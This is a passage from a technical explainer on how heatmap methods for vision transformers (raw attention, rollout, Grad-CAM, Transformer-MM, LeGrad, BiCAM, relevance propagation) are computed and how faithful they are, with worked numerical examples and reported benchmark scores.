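# Patch heatmaps for vision transformers: what they show and how faithful they are

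## What is a patch heatmap, and what would make it faithful?

A vision transformer is a neural network that classifies an image by cutting it into small squares, called patches, and exchanging information between them. A patch heatmap gives each patch a score for how much it supposedly counted towards one prediction. The scores are usually drawn as colours over the image, with the warmest colours on the highest-scoring patches. People want these maps because a classifier can identify a bird correctly from either the bird itself or the branch it sits on, and the predicted label is the same in both cases.

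*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation, where it works on words. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the Vision Transformer, or ViT, which takes image patches instead. ViT did best after training on some 300 million images. *Training data-efficient image transformers & distillation through attention* (Touvron, Cord and colleagues, 2020) introduced DeiT, which keeps ViT's architecture but changes the training so that the roughly 1.3 million labelled photographs in ImageNet are enough. *Swin Transformer* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2021) introduced Swin, which changes the architecture itself.

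### One image through DeiT

The base model, DeiT-B, cuts a 224×224-pixel colour photograph into a 14×14 grid of 196 patches, each 16×16 pixels. With three colour values per pixel, a patch amounts to 768 numbers. One linear layer, the same for all patches, maps these to a new vector of 768 numbers, called the patch's token. The later layers don't take the order of the tokens into account, so the model first adds to each token a learned vector for its position. The model also uses one more token, the class token, which starts as the same learned vector for every photograph and so initially contains no information about the picture.

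The 197 tokens pass through 12 layers, each with two steps. Only the first step, self-attention, moves information between tokens. From every token it computes three shorter vectors by learned linear maps: a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key measures how well the two match, and the better the match, the more of the second token's value flows into the first. With the queries, keys and values of all tokens stacked into matrices Q, K and V, the whole operation is

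$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

where d is the length of a query or key, 64 in DeiT. The softmax works on one row at a time: it exponentiates every entry and divides by the row's total, which leaves 197 positive weights that add up to 1. The class token's row therefore lists how much weight each patch gets when the class token is updated. As for the square root, Vaswani and colleagues note that if the components of query and key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d. They suspected that large products push the softmax into a region where its gradients become extremely small, and dividing by √d (here 8) counteracts this.

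DeiT-B runs the operation 12 times in parallel in each layer, and each run, called a head, has its own learned maps. The layer joins the 12 outputs and mixes them with another linear map. Across its 12 layers, the model computes 144 attention matrices for a single photograph, or about 5.6 million weights, so no single matrix could count as "the attention" of the model. The heads also differ in how far across the image they gather information. Dosovitskiy and colleagues measured this distance in ViT and found that some heads in the lowest layers already covered most of the image, while others there stayed local.

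The second step of a layer is a small feed-forward network that treats each token separately. It widens the vector to 3,072 numbers, applies a nonlinear function and narrows it back to 768. Around both steps run residual connections, which means that the layer adds its result to the token and does not overwrite it:

$$z' = z + \text{MSA}(\text{LN}(z)), \qquad z_{\text{next}} = z' + \text{MLP}(\text{LN}(z'))$$

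Here z stands for the tokens, MSA for attention with all its heads, MLP for the feed-forward network and LN for layer normalisation, a rescaling of each vector. Because of the addition, a token keeps its earlier content even where attention contributes little, while also collecting content from other tokens. After a few layers, the token at the position of a bird's wing holds information about the wing and about every other patch that has been mixed into it. A score for that token is therefore not necessarily a score for the patch in the same place, and any method that computes its heatmap from a deep layer has to account for this.

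At the top of the network, a linear layer converts the class token alone into one number per class, 1,000 of them for ImageNet. The final states of the patch tokens are not used directly. Touvron and colleagues point out that during training the error signal arrives only through the class token, while the patches are the only input that varies, so attention has to carry information between the patches and the class token.

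The distilled version of DeiT adds a 198th token. In distillation, a network learns partly from the outputs of another network, called its teacher. The distillation token is trained to predict the teacher's label, while the class token is trained to predict the true label. The default teacher is a convolutional network, an older type of image classifier that slides small filters across the picture. Each of the two tokens has its own linear classifier, and at test time the model adds their softmax outputs. Distillation raises DeiT-B's accuracy on ImageNet from 81.8% to 83.4%. Because the prediction depends on both tokens, a heatmap computed from the class token alone covers only one of them.

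### What Swin does differently

Swin starts from much finer patches of 4×4 pixels, which form a grid of 56×56, or 3,136 tokens. Full attention among these tokens would take almost ten million attention weights per head and layer. Liu and colleagues reduce this to about 154,000 by confining attention to windows of 7×7 tokens. If the windows were fixed, neighbouring tokens on opposite sides of a boundary could never attend to each other directly, so every second layer shifts the windows by three tokens in each direction. In the smallest model, Swin-T, shifting raises ImageNet accuracy from 80.2% to 81.3%. Swin also represents position differently, by adding a learned bias inside the softmax of the attention formula that depends only on the relative position of two tokens.

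Swin merges tokens between its four stages. It concatenates the vectors of each 2×2 block of neighbours and maps them linearly to a single new token, which halves the grid in both directions, from 56×56 to 28×28, 14×14 and finally 7×7. Swin therefore has the coarser final grid despite its finer input grid, with each final cell corresponding to a block of 32×32 pixels. At this stage, one window spans the entire grid. To classify the image, Swin averages the 49 remaining tokens and applies a linear classifier to the average, which Liu and colleagues found to be as accurate as using a class token. Because Swin has no class token, heatmap methods that depend on that token's row of attention weights can't be applied to it.

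### The number that a heatmap explains

Wu, Kang and colleagues (2024) describe the usual way to make a transformer heatmap in *On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations*. An attribution method takes a trained model, an image and a class, and estimates a score for each token. Interpolation then spreads these scores over the pixels. With DeiT, this turns 196 scores into 50,176 pixel values. The soft outlines of a published heatmap can therefore come from the interpolation, even if the method resolved nothing finer than a patch.

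The scores refer to one number, the class score, and there are two candidates for it. One is the raw output of the linear layer for class c, called the logit and written S_c. The other is the probability that a softmax over all classes makes of it:

$$P_c = \frac{\exp S_c}{\sum_k \exp S_k}$$

A class's logit and its probability can change independently. Suppose a model has two classes, with logits of 5 for "bird" and 3 for "squirrel", so the probability of "bird" is 0.88. If hiding a patch raises the squirrel logit to 5 and leaves the bird logit unchanged, the probability of "bird" drops to 0.5, even though the evidence for a bird, as measured by its logit, is the same.

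Early work on convolutional networks did not settle whether to use a class's logit or its probability. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013), which generated images that maximise a class score, used the logit because an image can reach a high probability just by lowering the scores of the other classes. *A New Method to Visualize Deep Neural Networks* (2016) compared the two on photographs whose top three classes were closely related, such as dog breeds. The logit maps looked very similar across the related classes, while the probability maps looked rather different. *Score-CAM* (2019) favoured the probability. On a picture of a boxer dog and a tiger cat, its map for "cat" highlighted both animals when it used the logit and separated them only when it used the probability.

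Both choices are defensible, since asking which patches support "cat" is different from asking which patches support "cat" over "dog". Comparing two heatmaps as rivals is misleading if they were made to answer different questions.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) draws a distinction for language models that also applies to image models. An explanation is faithful to the extent that it reflects how the model reached its prediction, and plausible to the extent that it convinces people. In the paper's example, a judge reads a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation of the forecast. An explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst combination, because the judge then relies on reasoning the model never used.

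They argue that people therefore can't test faithfulness by judging an explanation's quality, because anyone who knew how the model reasoned would not need the explanation. Showing that users perform better with an explanation doesn't establish that it is faithful either. They imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would soon get better at telling good outputs from bad ones, even though the highlights had nothing to do with the model's decision.

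The same gap exists in pictures. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI scans, observes that a heatmap can overlap a lesion because of the image's structure or preprocessing, without showing the evidence that the model used. A faithful map can also look wrong. Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues (2026) note in *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision*, a review of 57 papers on heatmap methods, that a faithful map can reveal a shortcut that people do not want the model to take.

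Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari (2025) argue in *There is More to Attention* that faithfulness is not enough on its own, and that a map that isn't strictly faithful may still be useful to people. They therefore compared heatmaps with recordings of where people looked while identifying the architectural style of historical buildings in Mexico, which were available for 284 images. One of their own methods, a filtered version of attention, agreed best with human gaze and also scored best on deletion and insertion tests, which are meant to measure faithfulness. But agreement with gaze doesn't show that a map is faithful. If a network had learned to recognise colonial churches by the colour of the sky, a faithful map would have to highlight the sky, where few viewers would have looked.

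Wu and colleagues define faithfulness in a way that can be checked. Pixels with higher scores should influence the model's prediction more than pixels with lower scores, and larger differences in score should correspond to larger differences in influence. This influence is specific to one model. *Transferring Visual Explainability from Self-Explaining to Prediction-Only Vision Transformers via Task Arithmetic* (2025) makes this explicit by defining faithfulness as a property of an explanation and a model together. A map can therefore be faithful to one classifier and unfaithful to another that gives the same answer on the same photograph.

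Three kinds of test are most common. The deletion test removes the highest-scored patches first and records how fast the class score falls. The insertion test starts from an empty or blurred image, adds the highest-scored parts first and records how fast the class score rises. The localisation test checks whether the heatmap falls on the object that people marked in the image. This test cannot establish what caused the decision, an objection raised in *RISE* (2018), which proposed the other two tests.

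### Two classifiers with four patches

All of this assumes that some parts of the input matter more than others and that the parts contribute independently of one another. Jacovi and Goldberg call this the linearity assumption and spell it out without endorsing it. To see what happens when it fails, it helps to know the right answer in advance, but Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) note in *Does Explainability Transfer?* that a ground truth for visual explanations is rarely available outside synthetic settings. The example that follows is therefore synthetic, and small enough to write down in full.

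An image has four patches, showing a bird's head, its wing, some sky and a branch. Two invented classifiers each output a probability for the class "bird". Sky and branch make no difference to either of them, whether visible or hidden, so four cases describe everything the classifiers do:

| Visible parts of the bird | "Either-part" classifier | "Both-parts" classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.1 | 0.1 |
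| Head only | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Wing only | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Head and wing | 0.9 | 0.9 |

For the either-part classifier, the head or the wing alone is nearly enough, while the both-parts classifier needs them together. Both classifiers score 0.9 on the complete image, so that score doesn't distinguish them.

It seems easy to agree that a faithful heatmap should give sky and branch a score of zero, and head and wing equal scores, since the classifiers treat them alike. It is harder to say how high that equal score should be, because the head's effect depends on whether the wing is visible. Hiding the head in the complete image lowers the either-part classifier's score by 0.1 and the both-parts classifier's by 0.7. Adding the head to an image that shows neither part raises their scores by 0.7 and 0.1. Independent contributions can't reproduce the table either. Head and wing would have to contribute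 0.4 each to raise the score from 0.1 to 0.9, but then either part alone would score 0.5, which is wrong for both classifiers.

Giving head and wing 0.4 each would also produce the same heatmap for two models that work in nearly opposite ways. Is that heatmap faithful to both models, one, or neither? If the two heatmaps should differ, which model's should show the brighter head?

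## How are heatmaps made from attention weights and gradients?

A method can tell the two bird classifiers apart only if it uses their output. The simplest transformer heatmaps don't, because they use only attention weights, which the model computes before it scores any class.

### Raw attention

For DeiT, a raw-attention heatmap starts from the class token's row of attention weights in the last layer. Averaging the row over the 12 heads and dropping the class token's weight on itself leaves one number for each patch. The model has already computed the weights, so the map takes almost no extra computation.

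The map also leaves out most of what the model does. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, point out that a head combines queries, keys and values, while the weights reflect only the queries and keys. Even when a patch has a high weight, its value could be evidence for "bird", evidence against it, or close to zero. The map also omits the first 11 layers, yet *Attention Guided CAM* (2024) notes that skip connections link the classifier directly to the class token's attention in every layer. Šula (2026), in *Faithful Attention Attribution in Vision Transformers for Chest X-Ray Interpretation*, adds that the map omits the feed-forward networks and layer normalisation. Šula also describes an experiment in which researchers trained models to give very little attention to certain features they still relied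 on heavily, and the resulting attention patterns fooled human evaluators.

### Rollout

Rollout also uses the other layers. *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) introduced it for language models. Rollout treats attention weights as the proportions in which tokens mix, and traces this mixing back to the input.

Let W be one layer's attention matrix, averaged over its heads. If attention and the residual connection were all there was to a layer, it would turn the tokens z into z + Wz, or (W + I)z, where I is the identity matrix. Each row of W + I adds up to 2, so rollout halves it and then multiplies the matrices of all L layers, with later layers on the left:

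$$A_l = 0.5\,W_l + 0.5\,I, \qquad \text{Rollout} = A_L \cdots A_2 A_1$$

Each entry of the matrix product sums the weights of all paths from one input token to one final token. A path's weight is the product of the weights along it. The heatmap is the class token's row in that matrix.

Take a model with two layers and three tokens: the class token CLS and two patches, a and b. In layer 1, CLS attends to (CLS, a, b) with weights (0.2, 0.6, 0.2), and in layer 2 with weights (0.2, 0.2, 0.6). Both patches have the row (0, 0.5, 0.5) in both layers. Adding the identity and halving gives

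$$A_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.3 & 0.1 \\ 0 & 0.75 & 0.25 \\ 0 & 0.25 & 0.75 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.1 & 0.3 \\ 0 & 0.75 & 0.25 \\ 0 & 0.25 & 0.75 \end{pmatrix}$$

The first row of A₂A₁ is then

$$0.6\,(0.6,\ 0.3,\ 0.1) + 0.1\,(0,\ 0.75,\ 0.25) + 0.3\,(0,\ 0.25,\ 0.75) = (0.36,\ 0.33,\ 0.31)$$

In the last layer, CLS gave b three times as much attention as a, but the rollout map puts a slightly ahead. This is partly reasonable, because CLS had already collected a good deal from a in layer 1, and a quarter of b's token came from a by the time CLS attended to it. The result also depends on assuming that every value counts equally and that the residual path always carries exactly half. If the values in layer 2 were much larger than those in layer 1, CLS would contain more of b than of a.

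With 12 layers, the levelling usually goes further. Each row still adds up to 1, but the rows tend to become more alike with each multiplication, which Su and Luo (2026) call over-smoothing in *What Helps—and What Hurts*. Averaging the heads makes this worse because, as Ayyar and colleagues observe, heads with nearly flat attention dilute those with strongly uneven attention. Their method therefore rolls out each head separately and combines the heads only at the end.

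Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a six-layer model they trained to predict whether the next verb in a sentence would be singular or plural. They blanked out one word at a time and measured the change in the probability of the correct answer. Over 2,000 sentences, the class token's last-layer attention had an average rank correlation of 0.29 with these changes, and rollout had 0.71. On a pretrained sentiment classifier, they used input gradients for comparison, and the correlations were only 0.09 for last-layer attention and 0.13 for rollout. They advise caution in interpreting the weights because the method makes many simplifying assumptions.

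The rollout formula contains no class score, so the maps for "bird" and "squirrel" are identical. Cheng (2025) makes the same criticism of raw attention. Jo, Jang and Park (2026), in *Decision-Aware Attention Propagation for Vision Transformer Explainability*, measured how much a method's ranking of patches changes between the predicted class and its strongest rival. Rollout and GMAR both scored 0.000 on all four sizes of ViT they tested. GMAR, an earlier method of theirs, uses gradients to weight each head before rollout, so weighting whole heads was evidently not enough to make the map depend on the class.

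### What a gradient adds

A gradient measures how much the class score would change if some quantity inside the model changed slightly. Each class has its own score and therefore its own gradients. For a small change δA in the attention weights, Bousselham (2025) gives the first-order approximation

$$s(A + \delta A) \approx s(A) + \left\langle \frac{\partial s}{\partial A},\ \delta A \right\rangle$$

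where s is the class score and the angle brackets mean multiplying matching entries and adding up the products. Setting a single weight to zero should therefore lower the score by about the weight times its gradient. This product is a natural estimate of what one connection contributed. It is only an estimate, because the score is not a linear function of the weights, and because the softmax makes it impossible to lower one weight without raising others in the same row.

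The gradient also brings back the values that raw attention leaves out. Since a head's output o_i for token i is the sum of the values v_j weighted by A_ij, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial s}{\partial A_{ij}} = \frac{\partial s}{\partial o_i} \cdot v_j$$

The gradient is positive if patch j's value raises the score for "bird" and negative if it lowers the score.

Ayyar and colleagues tested their method on photographs of Mexican buildings, with and without multiplying attention by its gradient. Multiplying improved the average deletion score from 0.323 to 0.282, where lower is better, and the insertion score from 0.867 to 0.878. The gains are modest, given that the deletion scores had a standard deviation of about 0.15 across images.

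Gradients can in principle separate the either-part classifier from the both-parts classifier. They measure the effect of small changes to the complete image, so they are closer to hiding the bird's head than to adding it to an empty picture. The head should therefore get a low score from the either-part classifier and a high one from the both-parts classifier. However, the finished heatmap usually doesn't show this difference. *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (Wall, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the typical last step as rescaling the map so that its lowest score becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1. After that, head and wing are at 1 and sky and branch at 0 for both classifiers. The colours of such a heatmap can be compared between patches of one image, but not between models.

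### Grad-CAM on a grid of tokens

Grad-CAM comes from convolutional networks, whose layers produce stacks of small image-like maps called channels. It weights each channel by its average gradient, adds the channels up and sets negative results to zero. To apply it to DeiT, one drops the class token, arranges the 196 patch tokens in their 14×14 grid and treats the 768 components of a token as channels. With z_ik for component k of patch token i, and S_c for the logit of class c,

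$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{196}\sum_{i} \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial z_{ik}}, \qquad L_i = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k z_{ik}\Big)$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers by zero and L_i is the score of patch i.

The output of the last layer, which is normally used for convolutional networks, gives a blank map in DeiT. The classifier doesn't use the final patch tokens, so their gradients are zero. The map has to be computed from the input of the last attention step or an earlier point, where information can still pass from the patches to the class token. For ViT, *XAI Recipes for the HuggingFace Image Classification Models*, from the documentation of the widely used pytorch_grad_cam library, uses the output of the second-to-last layer.

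Swin does not have this problem because it averages its 49 final tokens, and the recipe for Swin uses these tokens after their final normalisation. Here the formula becomes very simple. The gradient for component k is the same at every position, namely the classifier's weight w_ck divided by 49, so

$$L_i = \text{ReLU}\Big(\frac{1}{49}\sum_k w_{ck}\, z_{ik}\Big)$$

Without the ReLU, the 49 scores would add up exactly to the logit minus the classifier's constant term. They would divide this total among the final tokens, but not among regions of the image, because each final token already combines information from several regions.

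"Grad-CAM on a vision transformer" can refer to many different methods, though. Wall and colleagues identify six places within a layer to take the channels from, including the normalised tokens, the attention matrices and the output of the feed-forward network. The channels can also be weighted by the class token's gradient instead of the patches' average gradient. With 12 layers, these choices alone allow 144 maps for one image and one class. When Wall and colleagues drew them for a photograph of a terrier, some maps concentrated on the object, others on its surroundings, and some looked almost inverted. Intermediate layers often gave more plausible-looking maps than the last one.

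An author who picks the most convincing of these heatmaps is choosing for plausibility, and readers usually can't tell that this has happened. Wall and colleagues found that 101 of 175 papers that applied Grad-CAM or a closely related method to vision transformers cited only methods designed for convolutional networks. Only 26 justified their adaptation or cited earlier work that explicitly applied Grad-CAM to vision transformers.

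The ambiguity may also explain some contradictory test results. Chefer and colleagues removed the highest-scored patches first and measured the area under the accuracy curve, where lower is better. Grad-CAM scored 34.1%, much worse than rollout's 20.1%. In a deletion test by Jo and colleagues on a model of the same size, Grad-CAM scored 0.248, much better than rollout's 0.397. The two tests use different images and measure different things, but Chefer and colleagues also used a particular version of Grad-CAM, which treats the heads' attention matrices in the last layer as channels.

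### Transformer-MM and LeGrad

The method that Chefer and colleagues themselves proposed, often called Transformer-MM, combines the path-following of rollout with gradients. For each layer, it multiplies every attention weight by its gradient, sets negative products to zero and averages over the heads:

$$\bar{A} = \text{mean}_h\big((\nabla A \odot A)^+\big), \qquad R \leftarrow R + \bar{A}R$$

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying matching entries. R starts as the identity matrix, since each token initially contains only its own information, and the method updates R from the first layer to the last. The heatmap is again the class token's row. Unlike rollout, the method does not halve the matrices it adds, so a layer whose attention had no positive effect on the class score leaves the map unchanged.

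Suppose that in the three-token model, the last-layer gradients for CLS's attention to a and b are 2 and −1 for "bird", and −1 and 2 for "squirrel". Multiplying them by the attention weights, 0.2 and 0.6, gives 0.4 and −0.6 for "bird", and −0.2 and 1.2 for "squirrel". Dropping the negative products leaves only a for "bird" and only b for "squirrel". Suppose also that the only positive first-layer product is for "squirrel", where b's attention to a has weight 0.5 and gradient 0.4, giving 0.2. Then b's token carries some useful content from a, so a receives 1.2 × 0.2 = 0.24 of credit for "squirrel". The final scores for (a, b) are (0.4, 0) for "bird" and (0.24, 1.2) for "squirrel". Rollout would give (0.33, 0.31) for both.

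On ImageNet photographs, the improvement over rollout is smaller than this example might suggest. Chefer and colleagues report the following areas under the accuracy curve for ViT-B, in per cent, with all maps made for the predicted class:

| Method | Highest-scored patches removed first (lower is better) | Lowest-scored patches removed first (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 23.99 | 45.55 |
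| Rollout | 20.05 | 53.10 |
| Transformer Attribution | 17.03 | 54.16 |
| Transformer-MM | 17.32 | 54.61 |

Transformer Attribution, from *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020), uses relevance passed back through the layers instead of the attention weights that Transformer-MM uses. The two methods perform about equally well, which suggests that Transformer-MM's simpler calculation loses little. Rollout performs slightly worse, probably because many ImageNet photographs have one main object, which a method can find without knowing which class it is explaining.

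LeGrad (Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues, 2024) uses only the gradient. After each layer, it averages the tokens, applies the model's classifier to the average and computes the gradient of the resulting class score with respect to that layer's attention weights. It keeps the positive gradients and averages them over layers, heads and receiving tokens. A patch can therefore score highly even if it gets almost no attention, as long as more attention to it would raise the class score. LeGrad measures sensitivity to a change in attention, while Transformer-MM estimates the contribution of the existing attention. LeGrad's use of the final classifier on intermediate tokens is questionable, because an ordinary ViT never does this. Even so, in tests by Jo and colleagues, LeGrad had the best deletion and insertion scores on the largest model, ViT-L, though not on the three smaller ones.

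### Keeping the negative evidence

Grad-CAM, Transformer-MM and LeGrad all discard negative numbers. In the three-token example, the −0.6 for b disappears from the "bird" map, so b looks irrelevant. BiCAM, by Su and Luo, keeps the sign. For each patch, it takes the dot product of the patch's value with the gradient at the class token's attention output, and multiplies this by the class token's attention to the patch. By the chain rule above, this is the same product of attention and gradient that Transformer-MM uses for the class token, except that BiCAM first flattens the attention somewhat by dividing the numbers inside the softmax by 2. It then adds the results over all heads and the last two thirds of the layers.

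In a photograph of an elephant and a zebra, the BiCAM map for "tusker" is positive on the elephant and negative on the zebra, and the map for "zebra" is the reverse. Su and Luo explain that a negative score means the patch's contribution lowers the class score under very small changes, which does not guarantee that the score would rise if the patch were absent.

To test the method on ViT-B, they removed all 196 patches one by one, once starting with the least important and once starting with the most important. They measured faithfulness as the difference between the areas under the two resulting curves. AGCAM in the table is the method from *Attention Guided CAM*, which also combines attention with gradients. The last column is for photographs from the VOC dataset that show two classes.

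| Method | ImageNet, least important first (higher is better) | ImageNet, most important first (lower is better) | ImageNet, difference | VOC, difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 0.4739 | 0.2053 | 0.2685 | 0.1481 |
| Transformer Attribution | 0.5140 | 0.1736 | 0.3404 | 0.4030 |
| AGCAM | 0.5298 | 0.1607 | 0.3691 | 0.4270 |
| BiCAM | 0.5478 | 0.1654 | 0.3824 | 0.4626 |

BiCAM scores 0.3824 on ImageNet, well above rollout's 0.2685, but most of that gap has little to do with negative evidence, since AGCAM reaches 0.3691 without it. AGCAM does slightly better than BiCAM when the most important patches are removed first, and BiCAM's advantage comes from the test that removes the least important patches first. This makes sense, because a method that sets all negative scores to zero can't rank those patches. In the VOC column, where pictures contain two classes, rollout falls far behind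 every method that uses gradients, which supports the earlier guess about single objects.

For the published version of BiCAM, Su and Luo chose the settings that made the map overlap best with the marked objects, although other settings scored higher on faithfulness. On VOC, using all 12 layers would have raised the faithfulness score from 0.4626 to 0.4746, and flattening the attention more strongly would have raised it to 0.4900.

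### Putting the class into rollout

In decision-aware attention propagation (DAP), Jo and colleagues first compute a Grad-CAM map for the class and rescale it to run from 0 to 1, which gives each patch j a factor d_j. In every layer, they add the identity to the attention matrix, multiply the attention paid to each patch j by d_j, and rescale each row to add up to 1. They then combine the layers as in ordinary rollout. Paths through patches with a low Grad-CAM score carry little weight, so the map depends on the class.

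On ViT-B, DAP improved the deletion score from rollout's 0.397 to 0.249 and the insertion score from 0.654 to 0.755, but Grad-CAM alone scored 0.248 and 0.748. On the smallest model, ViT-T, DAP did worse than plain rollout on both tests. Jo and colleagues also tried the simplest combination, which runs ordinary rollout and multiplies only the finished map by the Grad-CAM factors. When they kept only the top 10% of patches, ViT-B retained 62.9% of its confidence with the simple version and 63.3% with the full method. The full method clearly improved the agreement between its intermediate maps and its final map, but that agreement doesn't show that the maps are faithful to the model. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from Grad-CAM, and little from following its factors through the layers.

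In *FocusViT*, Ali, Raza and colleagues (2026) add up the positive products of attention and gradient instead of multiplying layers together. They give more weight to heads with larger gradients and skip the early layers, which they consider noisy. Of the six methods compared, FocusViT's scores had the highest correlation with the model's behaviour on each of five datasets, but the correlations ranged only from 0.03 to 0.16. They choose the number of layers to skip that gives the best faithfulness score on a validation set, for example in a deletion or insertion test, so the method is partly tuned to do well on the same kind of test.

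## How does relevance propagation trace a class score back to patches?

The gradient methods estimate what each patch contributed, but their estimates don't necessarily add up to the class score. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) instead treats the score, such as the logit for "bird", as a fixed amount of relevance. It passes this relevance backwards through the network, dividing it among the inputs of each layer until it reaches the patches or pixels. LRP predates the vision transformer. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019), which adapted LRP to language models, notes that it was originally designed to compute the contributions of single pixels in image classifiers.

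### The conservation rule

The central requirement is conservation. In every layer, as *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) puts it, the contributions of the neurons add up to the logit of the prediction. In a linear layer with inputs x_i and weights w_ij, each output j passes its relevance R_j to the inputs in proportion to what they contributed to it:

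$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij}}{\sum_k x_k w_{kj}}\,R_j$$

Suppose a layer has inputs x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1 and outputs y₁ = 3x₁ + 2x₂ = 8 and y₂ = −x₁ + 4x₂ = 2. If the class score is 0.5y₁ + y₂ = 6, then y₁ has relevance 4 and y₂ has relevance 2. Of the 8 in y₁, 6 came from x₁ and 2 from x₂, so its relevance splits into 3 for x₁ and 1 for x₂. The 2 in y₂ is the sum of −2 from x₁ and 4 from x₂, so its relevance splits into −2 and 4. x₁ therefore receives 3 − 2 = 1 and x₂ receives 1 + 4 = 5, which add up to the class score of 6.

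These numbers match how much the score drops when each input is set to zero. Setting x₁ to zero lowers the score from 6 to 5, a drop of 1, and setting x₂ to zero lowers it from 6 to 1, a drop of 5. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) points out that relevance always equals these leave-one-out effects in a purely linear network. One backward pass can then replace a separate run of the model for every input.

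By convention, if a layer adds a constant, called a bias, LRP treats it as an extra input that receives its own share of the relevance. For an activation function with one input and one output, LRP passes all the relevance to that input.

### Where a transformer breaks the rule

Attention multiplies queries by keys and attention weights by values, and both factors in each product depend on the image. For y = ab with a = 2 and b = 3, the linear rule treats b as a fixed weight when it computes the relevance of a, and treats a as fixed when it computes the relevance of b. Each factor receives the full 6, so the total relevance doubles to 12. Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024) prove in *AttnLRP* that the same doubling occurs in matrix products.

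The softmax causes a different problem. Even when all its N inputs are zero, each output is 1/N, so part of every output doesn't come from the inputs. A rule that nevertheless assigns all the relevance to the inputs can give some to an input whose value is zero. The next step backwards then divides by that zero plus a tiny stabilising constant. When Achtibat and colleagues tried two such rules on the language model Llama 2-7b, they got positive and negative relevances as large as about 10¹⁵ in magnitude. With their own rule, relevances stayed between −4 and 4.

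Relevance propagation can be sensitive to small errors at residual additions, even when it conserves total relevance. Suppose one component of a token is 1,000 and the attention step adds −999 to it, giving a result of 1 with a relevance of 1. The linear rule passes 1,000 back along the residual path and −999 into the attention step. These still sum to 1, but each is about a thousand times larger than the relevance being divided, so a small error in either can outweigh their sum.

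### Transformer Attribution

Chefer, Gur and Wolf's Transformer Attribution was an early attempt to deal with these problems in vision transformers. The method, described in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, starts with a relevance of 1 for the chosen class and 0 for all others. In linear layers it passes relevance only through positive contributions, so in the small example all of y₂'s relevance would go to x₂.

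Wherever two computed quantities u and v meet, in a matrix product or a residual addition, the method first applies the ordinary rule and then rescales the results. With R for the incoming relevance,

$$\bar R^u = R^u \cdot \frac{\left|\sum R^u\right|}{\left|\sum R^u\right| + \left|\sum R^v\right|} \cdot \frac{\sum R}{\sum R^u}$$

and the same for v. This turns the 1,000 and −999 into about 0.5003 and 0.4997. The explosion is gone and the sum is still 1, but so is the minus sign. The attention step, which had pulled the value down by 999, now receives almost half the credit for it.

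The propagation yields a relevance for every attention weight in every layer. The method multiplies these by the gradients, keeps the positive products and combines the layers, just as Transformer-MM does with the attention weights themselves:

$$\bar A_l = I + \text{mean}_h\big((\nabla A_l \odot R_{A_l})^+\big), \qquad C = \bar A_L \cdots \bar A_2 \bar A_1$$

The class token's row of C is the heatmap. Because of these last steps, the patch scores no longer add up to the relevance the method started with. Achtibat and colleagues object that the result is closer to a squared relevance than to a share of the class score, and that it leaves out evidence against the class.

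The 2021 evaluation used ViT-B. One test masked between 10% and 90% of the pixels in ImageNet's 50,000 validation images and measured the area under the accuracy curve. The other thresholded each map at its mean value and compared the result with outlines of the objects in 4,276 images. In the table, "LRP" propagates relevance back to the input, while "partial LRP" follows *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* and stops at an attention layer, here the last one. Mean IoU is the overlap between map and object divided by their combined area. All values are percentages.

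| Method | Highest-scored pixels removed first (lower is better) | Lowest-scored pixels removed first (higher is better) | Pixel accuracy | Mean IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 23.99 | 45.55 | 67.84 | 46.37 |
| Rollout | 20.05 | 53.10 | 73.54 | 55.42 |
| Grad-CAM | 34.06 | 41.52 | 64.44 | 40.82 |
| LRP | 41.94 | 43.49 | 51.09 | 32.89 |
| Partial LRP | 19.64 | 50.49 | 76.31 | 57.94 |
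| Transformer Attribution | 17.03 | 54.16 | 79.70 | 61.95 |

Full LRP ranked the pixels poorly. Accuracy fell almost equally fast whether the test removed the highest-scoring or the lowest-scoring pixels first, so the ranking contained very little information. LRP's maps also barely depended on the class. Switching from maps for the predicted class to maps for the true class changed LRP's score on the highest-first test only from 41.94 to 41.93, while Transformer Attribution's improved from 17.03 to 16.04.

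Most of Transformer Attribution's lead seems to come from combining relevance with gradients near the output, rather than from tracing relevance through all 12 layers. Using only the last attention layer gave 18.01 on the first test, which is better than rollout, and replacing the gradients with attention weights gave 18.23. Transformer-MM's similar scores fit this explanation.

### AttnLRP

LRP's failure in 2021 left it unclear whether relevance propagation itself was unsuitable for transformers or only the rules LRP used. AttnLRP replaces those rules and propagates relevance through every part of attention back to the pixels.

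In the product of attention weights and values, each output is a sum, O_jp = Σ_i A_ji V_ip. AttnLRP divides its relevance among the terms of this sum in proportion to their size, as in a linear layer. It then gives half of each term's share to the attention weight and half to the value. One attention weight receives

$$R(A_{ji}) = \sum_p \frac{A_{ji}V_{ip}}{2\,O_{jp}}\,R_{jp}$$

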